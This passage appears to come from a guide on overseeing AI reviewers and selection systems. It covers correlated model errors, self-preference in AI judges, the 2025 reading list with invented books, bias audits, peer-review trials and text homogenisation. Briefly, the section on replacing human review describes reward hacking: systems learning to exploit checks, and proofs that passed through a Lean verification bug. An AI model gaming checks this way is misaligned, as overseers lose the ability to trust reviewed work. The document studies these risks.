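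| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 155,397 | 123,393 |
| Code suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted, approximate number | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Not adopted, approximate number | 73,400 | 11,200 |

AI and human reviewers contributed almost the same number of useful changes, although developers adopted a much smaller share of the AI reviewers' suggestions. Developers therefore had to deal with (or ignore) over six times as many unused suggestions from AI as from people. Among suggestions labelled as fixing defects, developers adopted about 5,500 from AI reviewers and only about 330 from people. This comparison overstates the AI reviewers' advantage, because people often point out a bug without writing the fix, and because a model assigned the labels.

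An AI reviewer's suggestion may point to a real problem even if the developer doesn't use it. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unused AI suggestions that someone had replied to. In 28.7% of cases the suggestion was wrong, and in another 16.4% it was unnecessary. But in 24% the developer fixed the code differently, so the reviewer had probably found a real problem. Most AI comments get no reply, and those may be better or worse than the ones studied.

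Merge rates are weaker evidence of the quality of AI review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests containing AI-generated code. Among those that had received comments but no formal verdict, maintainers merged 127 of the 281 reviewed only by AI (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 reviewed only by people (68.4%).

The 23-percentage-point difference in merge rates doesn't show that human review makes a merge more likely, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. Many projects run an AI reviewer on every pull request, while people choose which ones to look at. If maintainers read only the changes they want, the rest will have only AI comments and a low merge rate, even if those comments are excellent. The analysis also leaves out formal verdicts, so the human-reviewed group is missing pull requests that people clearly approved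 or sent back. And a high merge rate isn't always good, since a reviewer who stops a bad change lowers it.

They also argue that noisy comments lead people to abandon pull requests. The study included 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that were closed without being merged. In 59 of them, most comments didn't mention a serious problem, according to a check based largely on keywords. But the study doesn't report the same measure for the merged ones. If their comments were equally noisy, noise can't explain why the others were abandoned.

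### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A second AI reviewer seems like a cheap way to catch what the first one missed. How well this works depends on whether they miss the same things. If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so 40 out of 1,000 errors get through. If ρ is 0.5, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, or 120 errors. If ρ is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 200 get through.

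If two reviewers are equally good, the number of extra errors the second one catches is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the extra errors caught, compared with independent reviewers, for the same price. A weaker reviewer can be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the first reviewer's. For example, if the first reviewer misses 20% of errors and the second independently misses 35%, together they miss only 7%.

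Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

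*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. Using another company's model as a reviewer therefore helps less than one might hope.

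The 60% is how often two models agree when both have failed, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. ρ depends on how often both fail in the first place. These studies also tested models that are now old, mostly on question answering, so a team has to measure ρ on its own work.

Self-preference is a reviewer's tendency to rate its own model's work too highly. It is a separate problem from correlated errors, which cause a reviewer to miss faults. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the preference grew stronger.

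An AI reviewer's bias toward text from its own model matters most when the reviewer gives a score or chooses between drafts. A team can test for this bias by having the reviewer choose between pairs of texts that people rated as equal, with one text in each pair from the reviewer's own model. An unbiased reviewer would pick that text about half the time.

Agents often review their own work. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent started a review of agent-written code, and in 94% of them that agent had written the code itself.

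### Setting up and testing an AI reviewer

1. **Use a different model with different information.** Give the reviewer the original request, the project's rules and the sources. Leave out the writer's explanation, which may talk the reviewer into the same mistake. Ask for evidence with each finding, such as a failing test or the passage that contradicts a claim.

2. **Plant known errors.** Take finished work that people have checked carefully, and put one realistic error into each of 100 copies. Past incidents and corrections are the best source: a missing permission check, a reversed comparison, a quotation with one word changed. The model under test shouldn't invent the errors, since it will probably choose ones it can recognise. Mix in 100 sound items, and keep the whole set away from anything that could be released.

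3. **Measure misses and false alarms.** Count the planted errors each reviewer misses, the ones both miss, and the sound items each one flags. If each misses 20 of the 100 errors and both miss 12, then ρ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. With 100 errors the estimates are rough: 20 misses are compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

4. **Send disagreements to people.** When both reviewers flag an item, send it back for correction. When only one does, a person decides. People should also check a random sample of the items that both passed, because the shared misses are there.

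5. **Repeat the test** whenever the model or its instructions change, with new planted errors.

To see how the work divides, suppose that 2% of the shop's 10,000 product descriptions contain an error and that the two reviewers perform as in step 3. Suppose also that, of the descriptions without errors, each reviewer flags 5% and both flag the same 1%.

| Result | Descriptions with an error | Sound descriptions | Share with an error |
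|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 144 | 98 | 60% |
| Only one flags it | 32 | 784 | 4% |
| Both pass it | 24 | 8,918 | 0.3% |

A single reviewer would have flagged 160 descriptions with errors and 490 sound ones. Three-quarters of its warnings would have been false, even though it would have flagged only 5% of the 9,800 sound descriptions, because errors are rare.

By the decision rule, if a $40 human check finds 60% of errors, checking each of the 816 disagreements is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $1,700. For items that both reviewers passed, the threshold is nearly $25,000. The shop should probably only spot-check those items, but check all the ones that involve allergens or anything else that could seriously hurt a customer.

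Real errors are usually subtler than planted ones, so the true miss rate is likely to be higher than the measured one. To help correct for this, the team should add each error that customers report later to the next test set.

### Replacing human review

The case for replacing human reviewers with AI is strongest where human review has already become a formality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most pull requests received a silent approval or no human review, while around 84% received an automated AI review. If no attentive expert would have read the code, the fair comparison for an AI reviewer is a reflexive click on Approve, and a $3 review that finds most known bugs is clearly better than that.

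Chowdhury and colleagues cite a report by Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. This doesn't show that the changes needed no human comments, because people may have stopped looking at them.

AI reviewers rarely question the purpose of a change, which is one argument against replacing human reviewers with them. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code asked for clarification, such as why the author was removing something. Over 95% of AI comments dealt with improvements to the existing code or defects in it. Such comments are little help when the code works well but does the wrong job, and a change that nobody discusses also adds to comprehension debt.

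A reviewer's misses also matter more when an agent keeps revising its work until it passes. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults each time it checks a change. When it catches one, the agent fixes it properly half the time and otherwise leaves a new fault. If x is the share of initially faulty changes that are eventually approved with a fault, then x = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × x. Solving for x shows that a third of these changes are approved with a fault, even though the reviewer catches 80% of faults at each check.

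Training can make this worse, because a system rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a properly verified proof. At least three proofs claimed for one AI prover depended on this bug. If even a proof assistant can be fooled, an AI reviewer that gives opinions is surely easier to fool.

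AI review can reasonably replace silent approval for low-risk work, provided that people keep sampling the results. For work in the high and severe tiers, it should be an extra check. Tests with planted errors could in principle justify relying on it more, but they would need a lot of errors. By the rule of three, a reviewer that catches all 100 planted errors could still be missing up to 3% of errors like them. To lower that bound to 0.1%, it would have to catch all of 3,000 planted errors.

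## Overseeing AI systems that select, rank and summarise

Planted errors can test an AI reviewer only if people agree on what counts as an error. People often disagree about that when a system picks books for a newsletter or ranks journal submissions. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a critique of scientific publishing, describes a test in which several editors of the same journal independently screened the same submissions. They agreed only modestly, because criteria such as novelty and likely interest are subjective.

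The audience is also badly placed to notice a problem. Anyone with the quoted book can expose a false quotation, but someone reading a list of ten recommended novels can't tell which others the system passed over. An author whose manuscript the system turned down knows only about that one rejection.

Editors can find factual errors in a selection, such as a recommended book that doesn't exist or a summary that misstates its source, by checking each item. A skewed selection is harder to find, because every item may be real and every statement about it true even though the system favours one kind of work for a reason the editor would reject, such as a famous publisher's name. To detect the skew, someone has to compare what the system chose with what it could have chosen.

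### The summer reading list of 2025

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a special section called "Heat Index", with a summer reading list of 15 books. The authors were real, but two-thirds of the books did not exist, according to VICE. One of the nonexistent books was a novel credited to Isabel Allende.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI to help with the research and did not check its output, Fortune (2025) reports. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. King Features, which is owned by the publisher Hearst and licensed the section to newspapers, said he had not disclosed his use of AI, and it stopped working with him.

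Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, reviewed the section before it was published. Willison (2025) quotes a follow-up report in which the company's marketing chief said it hadn't historically reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. Readers could not have known this, and the list had no byline. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* reports that chief executive Melissa Bell called it unacceptable that the paper didn't make clear who had produced the section.

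| Who | What they relied on | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Buscaglia | The model's output | Looking up each title |
| King Features | The writer | A publisher's page for each book, which the invented ones could not have had |
| Chicago Public Media | The supplier's standing | Any editorial review, even of a few titles |
| Readers | The newspaper's name | A byline, and a label saying that the section came from outside the newsroom |

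None of these checks takes much work. Anyone who looked up three of the 15 titles at random would have had a 98% chance of finding an invented one. In WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, Buscaglia says that newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate". That trust is reasonable only if someone earlier in the chain has checked the content, so a buyer should ask for a record of the check.

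The list became a scandal because it included books that didn't exist. If all 15 had been real, probably nobody would have complained, even if the model had left out every book from a small press.

### Summaries that misstate or leave things out

A summary can misstate its source or leave out something important. Many of the problems the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found in AI answers about the news were factual. Checking each claim against its source will catch a misstatement, but it can't find an omission, because there is no sentence to check.

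Suppose a shop has 200 customer reviews of a child's car seat, of which 180 praise its comfort and 12 report that the buckle came open. A model summarises them as "Customers find the seat comfortable and easy to clean." If some reviews do say the seat is easy to clean, every claim in the summary is accurate, and a checker who starts from the summary will approve it even though it omits the buckle reports.

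Besides checking the summary against the source, the checker has to list the source's main points and see which ones the summary omits. The checker should write this list before reading the summary, because people who have read a summary tend to see its points as the important ones. People disagree about what matters, so it is safer to have three people write lists and require the summary to include any point that at least two of them name. It should include a point about safety even if only one person names it. To check words such as "most" and "some", the checker has to count the cases in the source. When a model writes summaries in response to searches, the operator can do these checks only afterwards, on a random sample from the log.

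### What models pick and what readers pick

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured how far people and models disagree about what matters in a text. They took 120 web documents in which people had highlighted passages for their own purposes on a social highlighting service. They had 18 models rank every sentence in each document by importance, then compared each model's top fifth with equally large sets of sentences that readers had highlighted.

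In a typical document of 70 sentences, each set contained 14. Two sets will overlap somewhat anyway, because readers and models tend to pick sentences from the same parts of a document. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated this overlap by swapping each chosen sentence for others of similar position and length, and subtracted it.

| | Sentences shared, out of 14 | Expected from position and length | Extra agreement |
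|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agree unusually closely, even though they come from rival companies. The median pair of models had extra agreement of about 1.3 sentences, roughly twice the figure for readers. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

The method also exaggerates the gap. A model's set was its 14 highest-ranked sentences, while a reader's was a random 14 of all the sentences that reader had marked, typically about 21. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe applied the readers' procedure to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the gap halved. The models also all had the same instructions, while the readers had none, which may explain some of the models' agreement. One of the two researchers runs the highlighting service.

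The best models agreed with readers almost as much as readers agreed with each other, and no model agreed with them detectably more. A good model is therefore about as useful as another reader for guessing what a particular reader will find important. It is much less useful as a second opinion on another model's choices, because the two models may share preferences and make correlated errors. If many outlets rely on such models, any shared preferences could also add to homogenisation.

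Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared the sentences that only models chose with those that only readers chose. After they controlled for position and length, none of 11 surface features reliably separated the two groups. An editor who finds nothing odd in a model's picks has therefore learned very little about what is missing.

What a model selects depends more on the purpose given in the instructions than on their phrasing. When researchers reworded the instruction, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of its usual agreement with its own earlier answers. This fell to 39% when they asked it to predict what a reader would mark instead of asking it to rank sentences by importance. Some of the drop may be because the model is worse at the prediction task. Still, an editor should say who the selection is for and what it is meant to do, and needn't worry much about the exact wording.

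### Whether models favour machine-written text

A selection system that favours machine-written text puts people who write their own at a disadvantage, whatever the quality of their work. Laurito and colleagues tested for this bias in 2025 by having five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin re-analysed their data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Averaged over all combinations of models, the models chose the machine-written version about 78% of the time for products, about 61% for papers and about 63% for films.

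Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the study would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. Panickssery and colleagues found that models overrate their own summaries, but on a different task and with different models. Laurito and colleagues found a preference for machine-written text in general, so switching to another company's model would not remove it.

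The order of the two descriptions also had a large effect. In half of the runs with usable records, order alone decided at least 40% of the choices. A fair comparison therefore needs to show each pair in both orders. The five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other studies disagree about whether AI judges favour AI-written papers and summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that AI judges chose machine-written summaries over human ones, especially when the two shared little wording. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers favoured AI-written papers, which had a more varied vocabulary and longer words. But *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where AI reviewers gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human-written ones.

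The *AiraXiv* result is weaker evidence against a bias than it appears, because a reviewer biased towards the style of AI-generated papers might still have scored them lower if they were worse. Laurito and colleagues avoided this problem by having both texts describe the same thing.

Search systems can also skew a selection before it reaches a language model. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) uses the term "source bias" for the tendency of neural search models to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Older systems that match keywords show no consistent preference. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines how training contributes to the bias. A summary of the top ten results can be faithful to all ten and still reflect any bias in how they were ranked.

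### Names, institutions and languages

Researchers can test for bias towards an author by changing only the name on a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score the writing quality of four texts he had written, each under six filenames such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude". He collected 10,944 scores.

When a filename named an AI system, the average score fell with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon and rose with Claude Sonnet 5.5, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Scores for individual texts shifted more. With Gemini, one text scored 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey" and another scored 0.35 points lower, but the difference almost cancelled out over all four texts. Every score fell between 2.5 and 6.8, so a third of a point could easily change the order of a ranking.

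How Popov delivered the text also mattered. In a small additional test, he pasted a text into the prompt, and Claude scored it 0.69 points higher when the filename contained "Claude". When he attached the same text as a file in a different set-up, the label lowered the score by 0.28 points. An audit therefore has to test many texts in the set-up that the organisation uses.

Popov cites work by Rospocher showing that an author's publication record and institution influence AI judges. He also cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which human referees judged the same paper more favourably when a Nobel laureate was listed as an author. Replacing the referees with a model won't remove this bias towards prestige if the model can still see the names.

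The evidence on language concerns authors who use AI to improve their English. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied submissions to the journal Organization Science. Teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the native language were among the most likely to use AI for writing, but it didn't help them in review and may have hurt them. Human editors made those decisions, so the study doesn't test AI selection. An organisation whose system ranks submissions in several languages will have to run its own test, for example by submitting the same work in the original and in a careful translation.

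### AI in peer review and editorial triage

Three large AI conferences have tried using AI in peer review. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, gave reviewers at ICLR 2025 automated comments on their draft reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, added an AI review to each of 22,977 papers at AAAI-26. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared two policies at ICML 2026, one that banned reviewers from using AI and one that let them use it to understand papers and polish their own text.

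| | ICLR 2025 | AAAI-26 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI's role | Private comments on draft reviews | One labelled review per paper, without a score | Limited help for reviewers |
| Effect on reviews | 27% of reviewers who got comments revised their review, against 9% without | Survey respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria | About 7% longer |
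| Papers accepted with AI | 32.3% | No comparison | 26.5% |
| Papers accepted without AI | 30.8% | No comparison | 27.0% |

Neither randomised trial found a significant difference in acceptance rates, but this doesn't show that the same papers were accepted. Conferences accept a fairly stable share of submissions, so a change in reviewing could replace hundreds of accepted papers with others without changing the rate.

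The ICML trial also compared policies, and reviewers didn't follow them closely. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use that it prohibited. A detector classified about 59% of reviews as human-written for papers that the organisers randomly moved to the ban, and 37% for those they left under the looser policy. The policy therefore changed AI involvement in only about a fifth of reviews. If AI raised the scores in those reviews by 0.2 points on the six-point scale, the overall average would rise by about 0.04, which the trial might have missed.

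The ICLR comments improved some reviews. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew the pairs from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure is weak evidence about the typical review.

Respondents to a survey at AAAI-26 thought the AI reviews were best at finding technical errors and worst at keeping minor issues in proportion. Among reviewers and the senior members above them, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Still, a reviewer that finds faults well but judges their importance poorly is more useful for improving papers than for choosing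 between them.

Journal studies have found broadly similar results, on much smaller samples. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report preliminary results from only five submissions. An experienced editor gave the AI reviews an average of 4.1 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.7 for human reviews. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-generated reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human ones, with more about theory and less about data. An editor who relied on them might accept more papers with weak data.

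*AI as a peer reviewer*, a blinded study at a cardiology journal, compared AI and human reviewers' recommendations with the editors' final decisions. AI reviews matched the decision in 68.3% of cases and human reviews in 67.5%. The editors had presumably read the human reviews before deciding, which favours the human reviewers. However, half of the papers had been accepted, so guessing would have matched about 50% of decisions, and the AI did not recommend rejecting 8 of the 20 rejected papers. A recommendation that matches an editor's decision may also be wrong, since editors agree with each other only modestly.

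Editors tend to distinguish between assistance and decision. In *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship*, a group of editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals accepts AI help with triage, though with weaker agreement than on other points, and rules out relying on AI for core editorial decisions. In practice, the two are hard to separate. At some journals, editors reject most submissions at the first screening, so for those authors triage is the decision. Ranking submissions can have the same effect, even if none are rejected, when the editor starts at the top and runs out of time halfway down.

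An editor can guard against this by reading a random sample of the low-ranked submissions every month. *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes using AI as a journal's first reviewer if authors can see its evaluation and contest it. Appeals would reveal some wrongly rejected papers, but only those whose authors have the time and confidence to object, so the random sample is still needed.

### An audit procedure

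The steps below apply to any system that chooses from a pool, whether the pool is manuscripts, books or search results.

1. **Write down the criteria before the system runs.** Say what the selection is for, what makes an item eligible and what should count in its favour. List what should not count as well, such as the author's name or the size of the publisher. Without this, people can justify any result afterwards.

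2. **Keep the rejected items.** Store the whole pool exactly as the system received it, including the order, together with the scores, the model version and the instructions. If a search step reduced the pool first, keep what it discarded too.

3. **Compare with blind human picks.** Give two or three editors the same random batch, hide the names and the system's choices, and have each pick independently. Suppose everyone picks 10 items out of 200. Random picks would overlap by half an item on average. If two editors share four picks and the system shares three or four with each of them, its choices look about as defensible as theirs. Repeat this with several batches, because one is too few to judge by.

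4. **Swap labels on identical texts.** Change the author, publisher or stated origin and nothing else. First run the same texts twice without any change, since models don't always repeat their choices. To test for a preference for machine-written style, have a model polish some of the human-written texts, check that the facts are the same, and see whether more of them get through.

5. **Track shares over time.** For each group, record how many items were eligible and how many the system picked. A change in the picks alone may only reflect a change in what people submitted.

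### Auditing a books newsletter

Suppose a system picks 50 titles for a books newsletter from a pool of 1,000.

| | Titles in the pool | Picked | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small presses | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Other publishers | 700 | 44 | 6.3% |

Dividing 2.0% by 6.3% gives a ratio of 0.32, so a small-press title was about a third as likely to be selected. This ratio is unreliable when the counts are small. One pick out of 50 against three out of 48 also gives 0.32, but a single different choice would change it substantially. The numbers here are large enough to take seriously, because someone who drew 50 titles at random would expect about 15 from small presses and would get six or fewer only about twice in 1,000 tries.

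Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but there are others besides bias. Perhaps the newsletter covers only fiction, and just 75 of the small-press titles are fiction, compared with 550 of the others. The system would then have picked 8% of the fiction in each group (6 of 75 and 44 of 550). The editors might still ask why the newsletter excludes poetry, but the system would only have applied their criteria. Small presses might also supply shorter descriptions, or publish most of their books in another season.

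Conversely, equal selection rates could conceal a bias against small-press titles if the ones in the pool were stronger than the rest.

Suppose the editors find no such explanation. They take 100 descriptions and run each one twice, once under a small press's name and once under a large publisher's name. Titles near the cut-off are the most informative, because the name is unlikely to change the decision on a very weak or very strong book. The decision changes for 14 of the 100 descriptions, and in 12 of those cases the book is selected only under the large publisher's name. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the system responds to the publisher's name, which should not count under the criteria.

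The editors can then remove the names from the input and run the selection again. If the small-press rate stays low, something other than the names is keeping it low. The cause might be the style of the descriptions, which large publishers can afford to polish. The test with polished texts would help to show whether it is. Blind human picks would show whether editors who see only the descriptions also reject the same books.

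If the swap had shown no effect, the name would be an unlikely cause, but the gap would still need an explanation. Either way, someone should read the 294 small-press descriptions that the system rejected, which would take about five hours at a minute each.

The editors should also decide in advance which results would make them re-examine the selection. If small presses supply 30% of equally suitable titles, they should get about 15 of the 50 places, though chance alone will usually produce anything from 9 to 21. A single issue with ten small-press titles is therefore no cause for concern, but the editors should investigate if every issue has only ten for six months.

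## Measuring and protecting variety across many works

An audit of a books newsletter does not check how varied the available books are. If those books have become more alike, even a fair selection will offer readers less variety.

Checking works one at a time can't reveal a lack of variety, because variety is a property of the collection. Suppose a magazine receives 40 stories for an issue about the sea, and 25 of them end with a letter in a bottle. Each editor reads a few and judges them well made, perhaps correctly, but no one will see how common the ending is until someone compares all 40 stories.

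### The experiment with story ideas

An experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, made this problem widely known. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, offering each writer at random either no AI help, one story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Another 600 people rated six stories each before learning which writers had used AI.

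| Compared with writers without AI | One idea on offer | Up to five ideas on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (suits the audience, could become a publishable book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The stories got better individually but more alike as a group. The rise in similarity was small in points, but it was about a tenth of the range covered by the stories written without AI, which was only 8.1 points on this scale. Writers with access to AI also stayed closer to GPT-4's ideas. Offering five ideas instead of one raised the ratings further but did little to increase variety.

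Writers who were less creative on a word test they took beforehand gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the AI's idea but the stories become more alike. The writers could not notice the similarity because they saw only their own stories.

These were very short stories by people not selected for writing skill. A novelist who spends a year on a book has many more chances to move away from the first idea.

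### What later experiments add

Most later experiments have had similar results. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of software that people build by describing it to an AI, cites work by Padmakumar and He in which help from an instruction-tuned model made the content of people's writing less diverse. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites Moon and colleagues, who found that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. Their study compared human essays with fully machine-written ones, so it probably overstates how much variety is lost when people write with some AI help.

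*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports more uniform output only in some settings and finds that studies differ widely in how much AI helps creativity.

Individual works can become more varied while some kinds of work become rarer across the collection. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, researchers randomly assigned different amounts of the creative work to AI. Stories mixed 4.07 genres on average when AI did the most, compared with 3.45 when people wrote without it. But there were fewer stories based on personal experience, and more fantasy, crime and science fiction. An editor who counted only the genres within each story would see an increase in variety and miss this shift.

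### Measuring variety

The usual measure is average pairwise similarity. Software turns each text into an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over all pairs (780 for 40 stories) rises as the texts become more alike.

An average can hide how the texts are grouped. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, takes this into account. For n texts, it works as follows:

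1. Put the similarities in a table with one row and one column per text, with 1 wherever a text meets itself, and divide every entry by n.
2. Compute the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These show how much of the collection lies in each independent direction, and they add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, which is higher when the collection is spread evenly over many directions. The score is e^H.

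The result is roughly the number of completely different texts in the collection, from 1 to n. Two texts with similarity s have the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, which gives these scores:

| Similarity of the two texts | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | about 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The Vendi score's advantage over an average appears in larger collections. Suppose ten stories consist of two premises, each copied five times. Pairs with the same premise have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, so the average is 20/45, or 0.44, and the Vendi score is 2. If every pair instead had a similarity of 0.44, the average would be the same, but the Vendi score would be 6.

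Editors can do a simpler version by hand. They label each story with its main premise, calculate each premise's share of the stories, and use those shares in place of the eigenvalues. If one premise accounts for half the stories and two others for a quarter each, the effective number of premises is 2.8. This takes longer than running software, but it counts what the editors care about and doesn't depend on embeddings.

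Both scores need a baseline. Forty stories about the sea will be fairly similar whoever writes them, so the best baseline is a set of works that people wrote for the same brief without AI.

### When longer texts look more alike

Embedding similarity also depends on text length, so texts can appear to converge when they are only getting longer. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. With the embedding model DeBERTa, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, although the commenters and topics stayed the same.

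That rise is eight times as large as an effect Liu reported in an earlier study, in which conservatives on a Reddit forum seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Their comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments score as less similar, so measured similarity fell for three years and then levelled off, and the levelling-off looked like a shift towards uniformity.

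To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month. This placebo removed the content but still reproduced 81% of the gap between conservatives and liberals. On two technical question-and-answer sites, where answers had grown longer, a similar placebo reproduced all of the apparent convergence.

A change in the mix of lengths can have the same effect. Suppose pairs of short reviews have an average similarity of 0.45, pairs of long ones 0.60, and mixed pairs 0.52. If the share of long reviews grows from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 0.48 to 0.57, even though reviews of any given length are no more alike than before.

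Liu and Shu correct for this by sorting texts into five length bands, measuring similarity within each band and averaging the results. They also recommend running the placebo and using an embedding model trained to compare sentences. One such model they tested was almost unaffected by length, but another's scores rose from 0.45 to 0.61 in the truncation test, so using such a model isn't enough on its own. The Vendi score doesn't solve the problem either, because it is calculated from the same similarities.

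Another common correction is to subtract the average embedding from every text and rescale what is left to a standard size, but this can make the measurement worse. When Liu and Shu did this to Doshi and Hauser's stories, the AI-assisted ones appeared more varied than the others. AI-assisted stories are close to the average, so subtracting it leaves little, which the rescaling then magnifies.

Without this step, Doshi and Hauser's finding held up with all three embedding models that Liu and Shu tried. But the AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer, and when the DeBERTa result was corrected for length, the effect was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Random assignment makes the finding more reliable than comparisons over time, but length may explain part of the effect.

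Texts about the same news can also appear to share a style. On the Reddit forums, similarity rose in weeks with major political events because people were discussing the same events. A newspaper should therefore compare articles about the same event, or at least on the same subject.

### How alike different models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argue that models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended requests. They asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed only two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

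Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and re-analysed answers from 43 models in the original project. River metaphors appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones, while weaving metaphors appeared in only 3.3% of the old ones. "Two clusters" therefore describes the answers poorly, but answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied. The effective number of metaphors in the new answers was 6.2, and it fell to 1.9 after the researchers excluded answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one.

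Schaeffer and colleagues' other criticisms are more damaging. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it was a favourable example for the claim of convergence. Jiang and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which share almost nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison by pairing answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the level that the original study treated as convergence.

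Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some real similarity probably remains. But neither team collected answers from people, and people might well compare time to a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they do not rule one out.

### Which topics models bring forward

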